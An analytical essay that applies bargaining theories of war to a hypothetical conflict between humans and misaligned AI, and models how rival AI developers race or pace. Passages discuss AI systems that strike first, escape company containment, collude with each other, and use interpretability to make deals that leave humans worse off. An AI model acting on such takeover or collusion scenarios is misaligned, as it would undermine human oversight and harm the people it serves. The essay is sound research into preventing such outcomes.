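# Competition among AI developers and human control over the pace of AI progress

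## Why the pace of AI progress matters for bargains between humans and AI

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Most researchers who study misalignment try to prevent such systems, or to catch and contain them. Some ask what people should do if prevention fails and a misaligned AI, or many acting together, grows too strong for anyone simply to switch off. The AI would then be a bit like a rival state. It would want things that people hold, have some chance of taking them by force, and stand to lose a lot by trying. Parties in that position can bargain. The AI might get computing power, legal protection or room to pursue some of its own goals in return for leaving everyone else in peace.

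How long such a bargain lasts depends on how fast AI is improving. An AI that becomes much stronger next year will have little reason to stick to terms that reflected its weakness this year. The human side (all the people, companies and states in the bargain, taken together) can foresee this and may decide to fight while it is still stronger. Political scientists developed this reasoning to explain wars between countries, and their version is precise enough to quantify.

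### War as a failed bargain

Everyone who fights a war loses something by it, including the winner. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen anyway. If both sides know that fighting will destroy some of what they are fighting over, there must be a way to divide it that leaves both better off than a war would.

Fearon's example has two parties with $100 to split. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and neither will accept less than that in a bargain. Every split from ($31, $69) to ($69, $31) is better than war for both. A side with only a 10 percent chance of winning cannot expect much from a bargain, but there is still a range of divisions that both sides prefer to war, and it is as wide as their combined costs ($40 in the example). The argument assumes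 that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that it does not require a divisible prize, because the parties could draw lots at the same odds that war would give them and avoid the cost of fighting.

Something must therefore stop the two sides from reaching a deal or from keeping it. Fearon found two plausible obstacles. The first is that each side may know things about its own strength that the other does not, and may gain by exaggerating. If both of Fearon's parties were sure of winning, each would demand at least $80, and no split could satisfy both. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. This can happen even when each side knows everything about the other's strength and motives.

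A side that is growing stronger faces a commitment problem. It wants to avoid war while it is weak, so it would like to promise restraint. But no outside authority will enforce that promise, and once the side is stronger, it can credibly threaten war to get better terms. The declining side may therefore attack first, even if it does not expect to be attacked later. In Fearon's model, it does so because it fears the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept.

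Fearon's main historical case is 1914, when German leaders were watching Russia's army grow. Russia might have liked to promise restraint toward Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have pushed harder there anyway, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, but did not cause the First World War by itself. The argument probably deserves the same weight for AI, where fast growth would make conflict more likely in combination with other problems.

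### How large a step a bargain can survive

A power shift is a change in each side's chance of winning an open conflict. Powell worked out how large a shift must be to make peace impossible.

Suppose the stakes are worth 1 in every period and the winner of a war keeps them forever. Let p be the AI side's chance of winning, which rises once, between today and tomorrow. Let c be the human and AI sides' combined losses from conflict, as a share of the stakes.

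- If the human side fights today, it expects 1 − p(today) − (human cost) in each period.
- If it keeps the peace, it can get at most everything today. From tomorrow on it can get everything except what the AI could win by force, which leaves 1 − p(tomorrow) + (AI cost).
- With little discounting, meaning that the human side values later periods almost as much as the present one, a single day of having everything counts for next to nothing against all the days that follow. So peace is worth keeping only if the amount in the second line is at least as large as the amount in the first.

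Rearranged, that says:

p(tomorrow) − p(today) ≤ c

The left-hand side is the step size, which is how much the AI's power grows between one chance to renegotiate and the next. The right-hand side is what humans and the AI together save by not fighting. When the step is larger than the saving, even the most generous offer the AI could credibly make is worth less to humans than attacking now.

In this example, a conflict would reduce the stakes by 15 percent (c = 0.15), with 10 points of the loss falling on the human side and 5 on the AI. The AI's chance of winning today is 0.10. The table gives the human side's returns per period as percentages of the stakes.

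| AI's chance tomorrow | Step size | Human side fights today | Human side's best peace from tomorrow on | Room for a bargain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 80 | 85 | Yes |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 80 | 70 | No |

Dividing the 15-point loss from war differently does not change the answers, because it moves both of the human side's figures by the same amount. The conflict in the bottom row is wasteful for the AI too. With a 90 percent chance of losing a war today, it would gladly accept a permanent 15 percent of the stakes, and the human side would gladly grant that. But both sides know that the AI could insist on 30 percent once its chance of winning reached 0.35.

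Powell's exact condition is slightly looser. In Powell's model, war destroys a fraction d of whatever the winner takes, whereas in the simple version each side loses a fixed amount no matter who wins. With little discounting, the sides in Powell's model fight if the step is larger than d/(1 − d), which is about 0.176 when d is 0.15. In both versions, a step of 0.25 leads to war and a step of 0.10 does not. All of these figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real losses from a conflict between humans and AI, or the odds.

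Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) set up a two-stage bargaining game in which a rising player makes offers, a declining player accepts or fights, and the odds of winning shift towards the rising player between stages. They found fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller.

A bargain that passes the test can still be unsafe, because the human side can look more than one step ahead. Krainin (2015) showed that fairly slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, sometimes only after a delay. In the example above, suppose the AI goes from 0.10 to 0.35 in two steps of 0.125, each within the limit of 0.15. The human side still ends up with 70, whereas fighting at the start would have secured 80. A long enough interval on good terms between the steps could make up for the difference. But even if the human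 side kept everything until the AI reached 0.35, and discounted the future at 5 percent a year, the second step would have to come more than eight years after the first.

It also matters whether the declining side has a say in the other's growth, because growth it grants in small steps is much safer than growth it can't control. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which the rising side gains strength only from what the other concedes, such as territory, and each time asks for as much as the other will give up without a fight. As long as small concessions cause only small changes in power, the two sides never fight, however long this continues. A fight requires a concession that makes power jump, and when war destroys a fixed fraction of the stakes, the jump that guarantees a fight is again d/(1 − d).

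### Keeping the steps small

Between states, growth in power mostly just happens. Short of war, Germany could do little about Russia's railways and army reforms. But states sometimes bargain over power itself, and *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) proved that in a two-player model this is enough to keep the peace, however large or rapid the coming shift in power. The rising side gives up some of its future strength now so that it cannot break its promise later. The paper's cases include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their fleets, which involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

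Humans start from a much better position with AI than Germany did, because humans build the rising party. They decide how much data and computing power go into each new system. In principle, they could keep each step small enough, and space the steps far enough apart, for a bargain to survive. Deliberately advancing AI capability more slowly than is possible, but without stopping, is called pacing.

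The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which the journal *AI and Society* published in July 2025, arrives at a remedy of this kind. Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems with goals that conflict with human ones and with roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little danger. Much stronger ones would have no more need to bargain than people have with ants, because the cost of a conflict shrinks as the gap in power widens. (In terms of the condition above, c falls, and the largest step that a bargain can survive falls with it.)

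Goldstein expects AI power to grow for several reasons. Models improve at a fairly predictable rate as developers train them with more data and computing power. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, after a long period when models could not do the task at all. And AI systems that help improve AI systems could make growth self-reinforcing, a process called recursive self-improvement. Goldstein proposes to "cap increases in AI capabilities". People would limit the rate of growth and rule out recursive self-improvement by restricting how far AI systems may work on other AI systems. Goldstein gives no figure for the cap and does not say who would enforce it.

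Powell's condition suggests that a cap would have to limit each step in p to c at most. But p is the chance of winning a conflict that has never taken place, so a developer cannot measure it with a test. Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to convert a percentage of correct answers on a benchmark into a percentage chance of victory. In practice, a cap would have to apply to something measurable, like the computing power used in training. A small step in computing power could still produce a large step in p if a dangerous ability arrives all at once, so anyone who set the cap would want a wide margin.

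Goldstein also expects the AI side to object. An AI with almost any goal would find self-improvement useful, so the right to improve itself could become one of the main points of dispute. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because any limited right to self-improvement is also a limited power shift. This seems too pessimistic, because the condition allows limited power shifts. In Fearon's later model, the two sides repeatedly agree to such shifts without fighting, provided the declining side can refuse each one.

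A harder problem is that AI capability has value beyond the power it provides. Chadefaux's guarantee of peace assumes that sources of power, like cannons, have no other use. When a source of power also provides other benefits, giving it up means losing those benefits, and bargaining can fail. In Chadefaux's example, China might not be willing to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbors. Improvements in AI are much more like economic growth than like cannons, because the training that would strengthen a misaligned AI also makes a product more useful to its sellers and buyers. Pacing therefore requires the human side to give up something it wants.

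A single decision-maker might accept that drawback in exchange for a lasting bargain. The models above mostly assume one decision-maker on each side, but Powell and Chadefaux both examined what happens without that assumption. In Powell's model of a divided country, the faction in power may choose a war that leaves the country as a whole worse off if winning improves the faction's chances of staying in office. Chadefaux found that adding a third player can make bargaining over power break down. The human side has many players, including rival AI developers in several countries. Goldstein's cap works only if someone among them can set the size of the next step and enforce that limit on everyone else who builds AI.

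## Why the fastest developer sets the pace for everyone

Even if every AI developer accepted Goldstein's cap and tried to keep to it, the human side could still lose control of the step size. The AI side's chance of winning a conflict depends mainly on the strongest AI systems, whoever built them, and that chance affects the terms for everybody. Even without greed or fear of rivals, several developers can each stay within a limit and still produce too large a step together, or one can misjudge its own step and ruin the bargain for the rest.

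### How separate advances add up

In the running example, the AI side starts with a 0.10 chance of winning, and a bargain can survive a step of at most 0.15. Suppose there are now two developers, each limiting itself to an advance of 0.10, and that for now their AIs do not join forces.

If both developers independently find much the same improvements, their AI systems will be about equally strong, and the AI side's chance goes from 0.10 to 0.20. But developers also read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and study each other's products. If the second developer starts from what the first has just achieved and adds its own 0.10, the chance reaches 0.30. That step of 0.20 is too large, although neither developer broke its own limit.

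| What the developers do | AI's chance tomorrow | Step size | Human side fights today | Human side's best peace from tomorrow on | Room for a bargain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 0.10 independently | 0.20 | 0.10 | 80 | 85 | Yes |
| Each adds 0.10, the second building on the first | 0.30 | 0.20 | 80 | 75 | No |
| One adds 0.10 and the other 0.25, independently | 0.35 | 0.25 | 80 | 70 | No |

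In the bottom row, the slower developer's restraint makes no difference. The result would be the same if it had added nothing at all.

Real cases probably lie somewhere between the top two rows. Suppose there are n developers, each advancing by x, and a fraction s of every other developer's advance adds to what the leader achieves. Then:

step size = x × (1 + s × (n − 1))

If each developer advances by 0.10, the bargain fails once s exceeds 1/2 with two developers, or 1/8 with five. If all their advances add up in full (s = 1), five developers have to share the 0.15 and can advance by only 0.03 each. A safe limit for one developer therefore depends on how many others there are and how much they learn from one another, neither of which that developer controls.

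If the bargain were reopened after each developer's advance, each step would be small enough on its own, but Krainin's point about persistent shifts would still apply. Under the same generous assumptions, the second developer's advance would have to come more than four and a half years after the first.

The leading developer matters most because defenses that work against today's systems may fail against a much more capable one. Even so, measuring the whole AI side by its strongest system is a simplification. A very capable model that runs on a few guarded computers may be less of a threat than a weaker one that half the economy relies on. Trustworthy AI systems could also help people defend themselves, which would lower the AI side's chance of winning.

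### The unilateralist's curse

The arithmetic so far assumes that each developer knows how large its step will be. In practice, developers have to guess, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one will guess badly.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is about situations in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. If each member relies on their own judgment, somebody will take harmful actions too often, even if everyone wants what is best for the group. One of the paper's examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept the secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War.

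If each of N developers has an independent chance q of overstepping in a given cycle of development, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of speeding up in a given cycle, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. Over three cycles, that chance rises to 79 percent, compared with 27 percent for a single developer.

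These figures depend on the errors being independent. If all five developers trust the same faulty safety test, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one oversteps falls toward 10 percent. But when one does, most will overstep at the same time. Developers that use similar methods probably make partly similar mistakes, so the true figure may lie between 10 and 41 percent.

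In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each agent estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action does harm equal to one standard deviation of the error. A single agent would go ahead about 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent. The most optimistic estimate decides what happens, and that estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group, even though the average of many independent estimates tends to be accurate.

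The same effect makes the fastest developer faster than anyone intended. Suppose five developers each aim for a step of 0.10, but their actual steps vary around that target in a bell curve, giving each a 10 percent chance of exceeding 0.15. The largest of the five steps will then average about 0.145. To reduce the chance that any of them exceeds 0.15 to 10 percent, each developer would have to cut its own chance to about 2 percent by aiming for a step of about 0.07. These figures assume that no developer builds on another's work.

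Bostrom and colleagues recommend that kind of extra caution. Under their proposed "principle of conformity", people in such situations become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. Talking to the others can help but may not settle the disagreement. An agent can also correct for the problem without communication, by asking how good the action would be if everyone else had judged it to be bad. In one version of their model, a lone agent should act whenever its estimate is above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation. This correction works only if the agents know roughly how many others there are and expect them to be equally careful. It also assumes they all want the same thing, which is doubtful for companies that compete for customers.

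The paper also covers the reverse case, where one member can spoil something that requires everyone, such as a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it. If a bargain with AI systems depends on every developer keeping its steps small, any one developer can spoil it.

### Games with several human players

A model of a divided human side bargaining with a misaligned AI would be useful here, but existing models don't cover that case. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein devised a simple two-player game as part of an argument for giving AI systems certain legal rights. Humanity and an AI each decide, once and at the same time, whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore that both attack (an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice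 alone), even though both would be better off in peace.

*From Conflict to Coexistence*, an unfinished draft, tries to extend this game to more realistic human players by replacing humanity first with a single AI lab and then with a single state. The table shows illustrative payoffs, with the human player's first and the AI's second.

| Human player | Both attack | Only the human player attacks | Only the AI attacks | Neither attacks | Equilibria |
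|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 | Both attack |
| One lab, early on | 500, 200 | 2000, 0 | 0, 1500 | 4000, 4000 | Both attack, or neither |
| One state | 1000, 700 | 1500, 200 | 400, 1800 | 3500, 3600 | Both attack, or neither |

Peace becomes possible in the lower two rows because each side needs the other. An AI that relies on the lab to run it would gain much less from destroying the lab than an AI that could manage alone. If a successful attack on the lab were worth 5,000 to the AI, as in the original game, attacking would again be its best choice whatever the lab did.

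The payoffs of the state game in *From Conflict to Coexistence* imply that peace is the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, which means that it is the safer choice for players who are unsure what the other will do, although the paper describes conflict that way. The state does better by leaving the AI alone unless it thinks the AI is more than 77 percent likely to attack, and the AI does better by leaving the state alone unless it thinks the state is more than 78 percent likely to attack.

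But each of these games has only one human player. The draft has headings for a game between a state, a lab and an AI, for another that adds an international organization, and for one between two states and two AIs, but it gives no payoffs for them. A rough calculation suggests that games with more players would be less peaceful. Suppose any of five states could attack the AI, each decides independently, and an attack by one does as much damage as in the table. The AI would then prefer to strike first once it thought each state was more than about 26 percent likely to attack, because the chance of at least one attack would then pass 78 percent, the threshold when there is only one state.

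Other models also tend to leave out either rivalry among humans or the AI as a player. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats the "human authorities" as one player, who can either trust an AI or shut it down first. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human capabilities.) In *Who's Driving?* (2025), the players are developers, both states and private labs. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China.

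The closest formal result is about wars between states. In *More dangerous than dyads*, Gallop (2016) modeled three states that disagree about a policy, any of which can attack either of the others. The states know each other's strength exactly and can make binding deals, so neither of Fearon's obstacles applies. Under these conditions, two states would always have some deal that both prefer to war, but three states sometimes have no deal that all of them prefer. This is because each state has two possible targets, and a deal has to leave every state better off than any war it could start.

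Historical disputes fit this pattern. Gallop reports that about 15 percent of militarized disputes involving more than two states turned into wars, compared with 2 percent of those between two states. This is only weak evidence that involving more states makes war more likely, since more serious disputes may draw in more states.

The result holds for disputes over a policy that affects everybody, but not when the parties are only dividing up a good. A deal that gives an AI some share of the world's computing power is mostly a division. The pace of AI progress is more like a policy, because the same frontier affects all the parties. So the human side and the AI side might find it easier to agree on shares of computing power than on the pace of AI progress.

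Gallop also leaves out commitment problems, which the human parties may well have with one another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to rival states and argues that they might go to war before one of them develops superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

### Frequent small releases

Competition might also help a bargain, because a developer that may lose customers to rivals if it waits has a reason to release each small gain as soon as possible. Without rivals, it could work in private for years and then release one huge improvement. Frequent small releases would let people get used to stronger AI gradually and give them more occasions to adjust the bargain's terms.

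Splitting AI progress into small releases works only if the parties can renegotiate often enough. Suppose the AI side's chance of winning rises by 0.30 a year, in twelve monthly releases of 0.025. If the parties can reopen the bargain every month, each step is far below the limit, but if they can reopen it only once a year, the step is 0.30, the same as with one large release. To stay within the limit, they would have to reopen it at least every six months. Each time, the companies and states on the human side would need to find out how strong AI had become, agree on an offer and carry it out, but international negotiations often take years.

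Even monthly bargaining would not solve the problem in this example, because the human side would foresee the whole rise of 0.30. Small releases can prevent some sudden jumps, but they do not help if total growth is too fast.

The better argument for frequent releases is that they provide information. Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about who would win a conflict, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and such a war would be unprecedented and fought with new kinds of weapons. Each release gives outsiders another chance to test what AI can do, which could narrow the disagreement and make it easier to find terms both sides accept.

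Unreleased models weaken that argument, because the frontier is the most capable AI that any developer has, whether or not the public can use it. Suppose a developer's public models raise the AI side's chance of winning from 0.10 to 0.12, then 0.14, then 0.16, while a model inside the company would raise it to 0.35. If the internal model is misaligned and can already act outside the company's control, the real chance is 0.35 and the bargain is at risk, even though each public step added only 0.02. If the company has contained the model securely, the chance stays near 0.16 for now, but it could jump by 0.19 on the day the model escapes or the company releases it.

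In both cases, the rest of the human side would be bargaining using the wrong figures. The developer knows about the internal model and may have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it, and the AI side may know too. This brings back Fearon's other obstacle, private information about strength. Frequent releases would therefore be much more useful if developers also disclosed what they had not released.

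### Stored-up jumps

Another objection is that holding back makes a later jump larger. Developers might stop training stronger models while chipmakers kept producing faster chips and companies kept building data centers. Once training resumed, developers could use all the added computing power at once.

Suppose growth in computing power would allow the AI side's chance of winning to rise by 0.10 a year. Without a halt, developers would raise it in two yearly steps of 0.10, each small enough for the bargain to hold. After a two-year halt, they could raise it by 0.20 in a single step, which would be large enough to break the bargain.

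This is a good argument against stopping for a fixed time and then removing all limits. It is less convincing against pacing, because a limit on each step still applies when developers have spare computing power. If developers raise the AI side's chance by 0.05 a year when they could raise it by 0.10, it reaches 0.30 after four years instead of 0.50. The unused 0.20 does no harm as long as every developer keeps to the limit.

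But the limit becomes more dangerous to break as unused capacity builds up. In this example, the unused capacity passes 0.15 after three years. From then on, a single developer could end the bargain in one step by using all the capacity available to it. This is a real concern with five developers, each of which may misjudge or change its mind. Slow growth that nobody can enforce may leave people in a worse position than somewhat faster growth with no unused capacity.

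These numbers probably overestimate the store. Companies buy much of their computing power to train better models, so they would buy less under a lasting limit on training. Developers also learn how to build very large systems partly by building the ones in between, so a developer that skipped those would have more to work out. However, researchers could keep finding more efficient training methods during a slowdown, which would add to the store. Limiting the growth of computing power would shrink the store, but people also need that computing power to run existing AI.

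### Rivalry between AI systems

The AI side may be divided too. Misaligned AIs from rival developers could have different goals, and each might prefer a deal with humans to a world that another AI controls. In that case, adding up all AI capability would overstate the opposition humans face.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, formalizes this hope. The AI in the paper is much stronger than any government and gives no weight to human welfare. It wants something that people produce (zinc, in the paper's example) and can take it. But equally strong AIs are nearby, and people can move part of their production to a rival's territory.

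The local AI can take everything, which earns it S once. People then leave, and it earns only a smaller amount, s, in every later period. Or it can take less, which Thompson calls skimming, and earn T in every period, where T lies between S and s. It prefers to skim if:

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Here δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values income in the next period relative to the same income now. If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 40, the AI skims as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects superintelligent AIs to be patient because they have no natural lifespan.

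Thompson argues that even if people have nowhere to go, a patient AI will leave them enough to keep producing, much as a ruler who expects to stay in power has reason not to ruin the taxpayers. Even an AI with only one chance to take what people have cannot steal goods that do not exist yet, so people could produce only what they need to survive and require the AI to pay in advance for anything more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

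Competition provides only modest protection in this model. The local AI never chooses to trade, because it always gains more by skimming, so people keep some of what they make and get nothing for the rest. Moving away helps only if the rival AI takes less, which Thompson assumes, for example because the rival has less use for zinc. The protection also depends on the AI wanting what people produce. It might be more interested in the land and energy that people use, and if it could make its own zinc with fewer resources than it takes to keep people alive, it would have little reason to leave them any land or energy. Thompson suggests that people could pay an indifferent AI to limit the harm it does, if such a deal is easy enough to define and enforce, but people lack the means to enforce a deal against an AI that strong.

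The AIs could also stop competing and collude, which would turn Thompson's model into the case where people have nowhere to go. Goldstein describes how cooperation between AIs might develop, starting with small joint actions such as strikes at companies that use AI workers. They might then pool money for research that benefits them all, set up ways to make joint decisions and eventually protect one another by force. They could be dangerous even without a government, because loosely coordinated groups can fight a civil war.

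AIs may even be better than people at making deals with one another. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers AIs that negotiate over how to divide computing power, or over what goals to give a successor that they train together. They might use interpretability tools, which examine the inner workings of a model, to check that the others will keep their word. This would give them a way to solve the commitment problem that isn't available to people, and they could then settle their differences in ways that leave humans worse off.

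The rivals in Thompson's model also stay equally strong forever. If one developer's AI took a step of 0.25 while the others took steps of 0.10, the others might soon be too weak to protect anyone who fled to them. People can play AIs off against each other only while several are close to the frontier.

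## When rival developers race and when they hold back

Competition for customers gives developers a reason to go fast even when they judge the risks correctly. But a catastrophe would hurt every developer, whichever one caused it, so each would like the others to slow down and might be willing to slow down with them. Several formal models describe when developers race, that is, develop as fast as possible because rivals might get ahead. Two recent experiments put people and language models in a simple race of this kind.

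### An early model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The paper calls e enmity, and it measures how much the teams mind losing, so that when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

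Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance, so s = μ/(e × n), and the chance of disaster is:

1 − μ/(e × n)

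If μ is larger than enmity (e) times the number of teams (n), every team chooses complete safety. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners. Lower enmity makes the race safer. With five teams and μ = 2, halving e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent.

Knowing more about capabilities increases the danger in most cases. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

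| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When all capabilities are public, the best team takes risks if the second-best is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. Adding teams usually raises the danger, but in this second case it can lower it if capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five.

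Each team in this model chooses its safety level once, so no team can respond when a rival speeds up. That makes the model a poor guide to pacing, which depends on developers reacting to one another over time.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed whenever they like.

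- Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead.
- A safety threshold, which stands for things like the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate g. This rate is between 0 and 1, so a racing firm always outruns it.
- There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it there is a hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The hazard stays level or rises as the frontier moves further ahead.
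- A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm was in the lead.

Until then, each firm earns:

profit = e^(a × own capability − b × rival's capability)

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, a is the gain from a firm's own progress, and b is the harm from its rival's progress. Because a is larger than b, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

The hazard can change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number, the effective hazard h. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the safety threshold worth exactly as much to the firms as the real one. If the firms discount future profits at rate r, two tied firms at the threshold can expect the following, per unit of current profit:

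- If both pace at speed g forever, each gets 1/(r − g(a − b)).
- If both race forever, each gets 1/(r + h − (a − b)).

Pacing is worth more if h is larger than (1 − g)(a − b), the growth in profits that the firms give up by slowing down together.

A firm whose rival will race regardless loses (1 − g)a in growth by slowing down, because its own progress slows and the rival's does not. It will slow down alone, at least briefly, only if h exceeds this loss. The two cutoffs create three regions. The last column uses a = 2, b = 1 and g = 1/2.

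| Effective hazard | What the firms would prefer | Equilibria | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Both racing | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Both pacing | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − g)a | Both pacing | Pacing, but not racing | Above 1.0 |

These are equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on where the two firms and the threshold are now.

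The region with the lowest hazard can be the most dangerous, because the hazard there is too low to make profit-seeking firms slow down but still leads to catastrophe eventually. If the hazard is a constant 0.3 whenever the frontier is above the threshold, the firms will race, and they face a 26 percent chance of catastrophe within one unit of time and a 95 percent chance within ten. If the hazard were 1.2 instead, firms that began level at the threshold could pace along it and face no risk.

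Below the lower cutoff in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms would rather race together than pace together. Between the cutoffs, each is willing to pace if it expects the other to do the same. This resembles the games between an AI and a single lab or state in *From Conflict to Coexistence*, where peace and conflict were both equilibria. Neither range fits the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The model therefore mostly supports *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

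### Why a leader may refuse to slow down

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle region. They use the values in the table's last column, along with a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that rises in proportion to the distance above safety. They set the slope of that rise so that the effective hazard is 0.9. Two firms tied at the threshold would each get 0.4 by pacing and 0.3448 by racing.

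Suppose one firm is at the threshold with a lead of 0.10, meaning its rival would need that much time to reach the firm's present capability. The rival will race whatever the leader does. If the leader races too, it keeps its lead and gets 0.3448 times its current profit.

If the leader slows to a speed of 1/2, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. There is no risk in the meantime, but the leader's profits don't grow, because its own progress adds 2 × 1/2 = 1 to their growth rate and the rival's progress subtracts 1 × 1 = 1. This safe interval is worth 0.1504 to the leader. The two firms are then level and the race begins anyway, which is worth another 0.1892 after discounting. The total is 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less than the leader would get by racing from the start, because slowing gives up 1.0 in profit growth to avoid an effective hazard of only 0.9.

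If the rival were willing to pace after catching up, the second part would be worth 0.2195, and the leader would get 0.3699 by slowing down. So the leader's choice depends entirely on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. Firms can race in this region even though both would prefer not to. In another model, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, firms may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

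In the worked case, a race has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by about 0.66 units of time. Racing is still an equilibrium, partly because the firms discount the future so heavily that profit at that date counts for only 14 percent as much as the same profit today. Heavy discounting is built into the model, because the discount rate r must be larger than a − b, the rate at which profits grow in a joint race. For firms whose profits would double every year, this means valuing a dollar next year at less than 50 cents today. Most companies are probably more patient than that, and patience favors pacing in the model. Pacing would also be easier if the firms cared about the harm to everyone else, since the model counts only their lost profit when a catastrophe happens.

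Faster progress on safety also helps, because firms that pace can then move faster. If the hazard were a constant 0.9 above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the upper cutoff to 0.8, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium. But if the hazard rises gradually from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can move.

Whether tied firms pause also depends on how far the frontier starts above the threshold. If it is only slightly above, firms that follow the pacing strategy will pause and let safety catch up. If it is far above, they will race, because waiting would cost them too much profit and expose them to too much risk in the meantime. An agreement to pace may therefore fail if firms make it too late.

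### Hidden progress

Between the cutoffs, two firms can sustain pacing by threatening that both will race forever if either ever speeds up. The threat is less effective if a firm can speed up without the other noticing, as it could with an unreleased model.

Fudenberg and Koh extend their model by assuming that new capabilities stay hidden for a time L before becoming public and starting to affect profits and risk. A firm that abandons the agreed pace can race for that long before its rival responds, gaining a permanent lead of (1 − g)L.

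Suppose that a, b, g and r are as before and that the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then gives these payoffs, per unit of the profit a firm earns when its hidden capabilities first become public:

| Time before the rival finds out | Lead gained | Payoff from secretly racing | Payoff from pacing | Does pacing hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Yes |
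| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.382 | 0.400 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.400 | No |

Pacing fails once the firms' lag in finding out about each other's progress exceeds about 0.61. Both firms would still be better off if both paced, but each would now gain by cheating. Hidden models can thus create a prisoner's dilemma where there was none. The lag matters only in the middle region. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is, and above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold however long the lag is.

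Firms that want to hold back could therefore gain by revealing their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could track that progress from inside the companies.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals usually makes a race more dangerous, but their earlier model concerns a different kind of knowledge. Its teams learn how close the race is and can respond only by cutting safety. Firms in the later model learn whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace, which discourages cheating. Evaluators' reports would probably reveal both kinds of information, so they are likely to help most when the companies already have an agreed pace.

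The lag model optimistically assumes that hidden capabilities create no risk until the firm deploys them, but a misaligned internal model could be dangerous before then.

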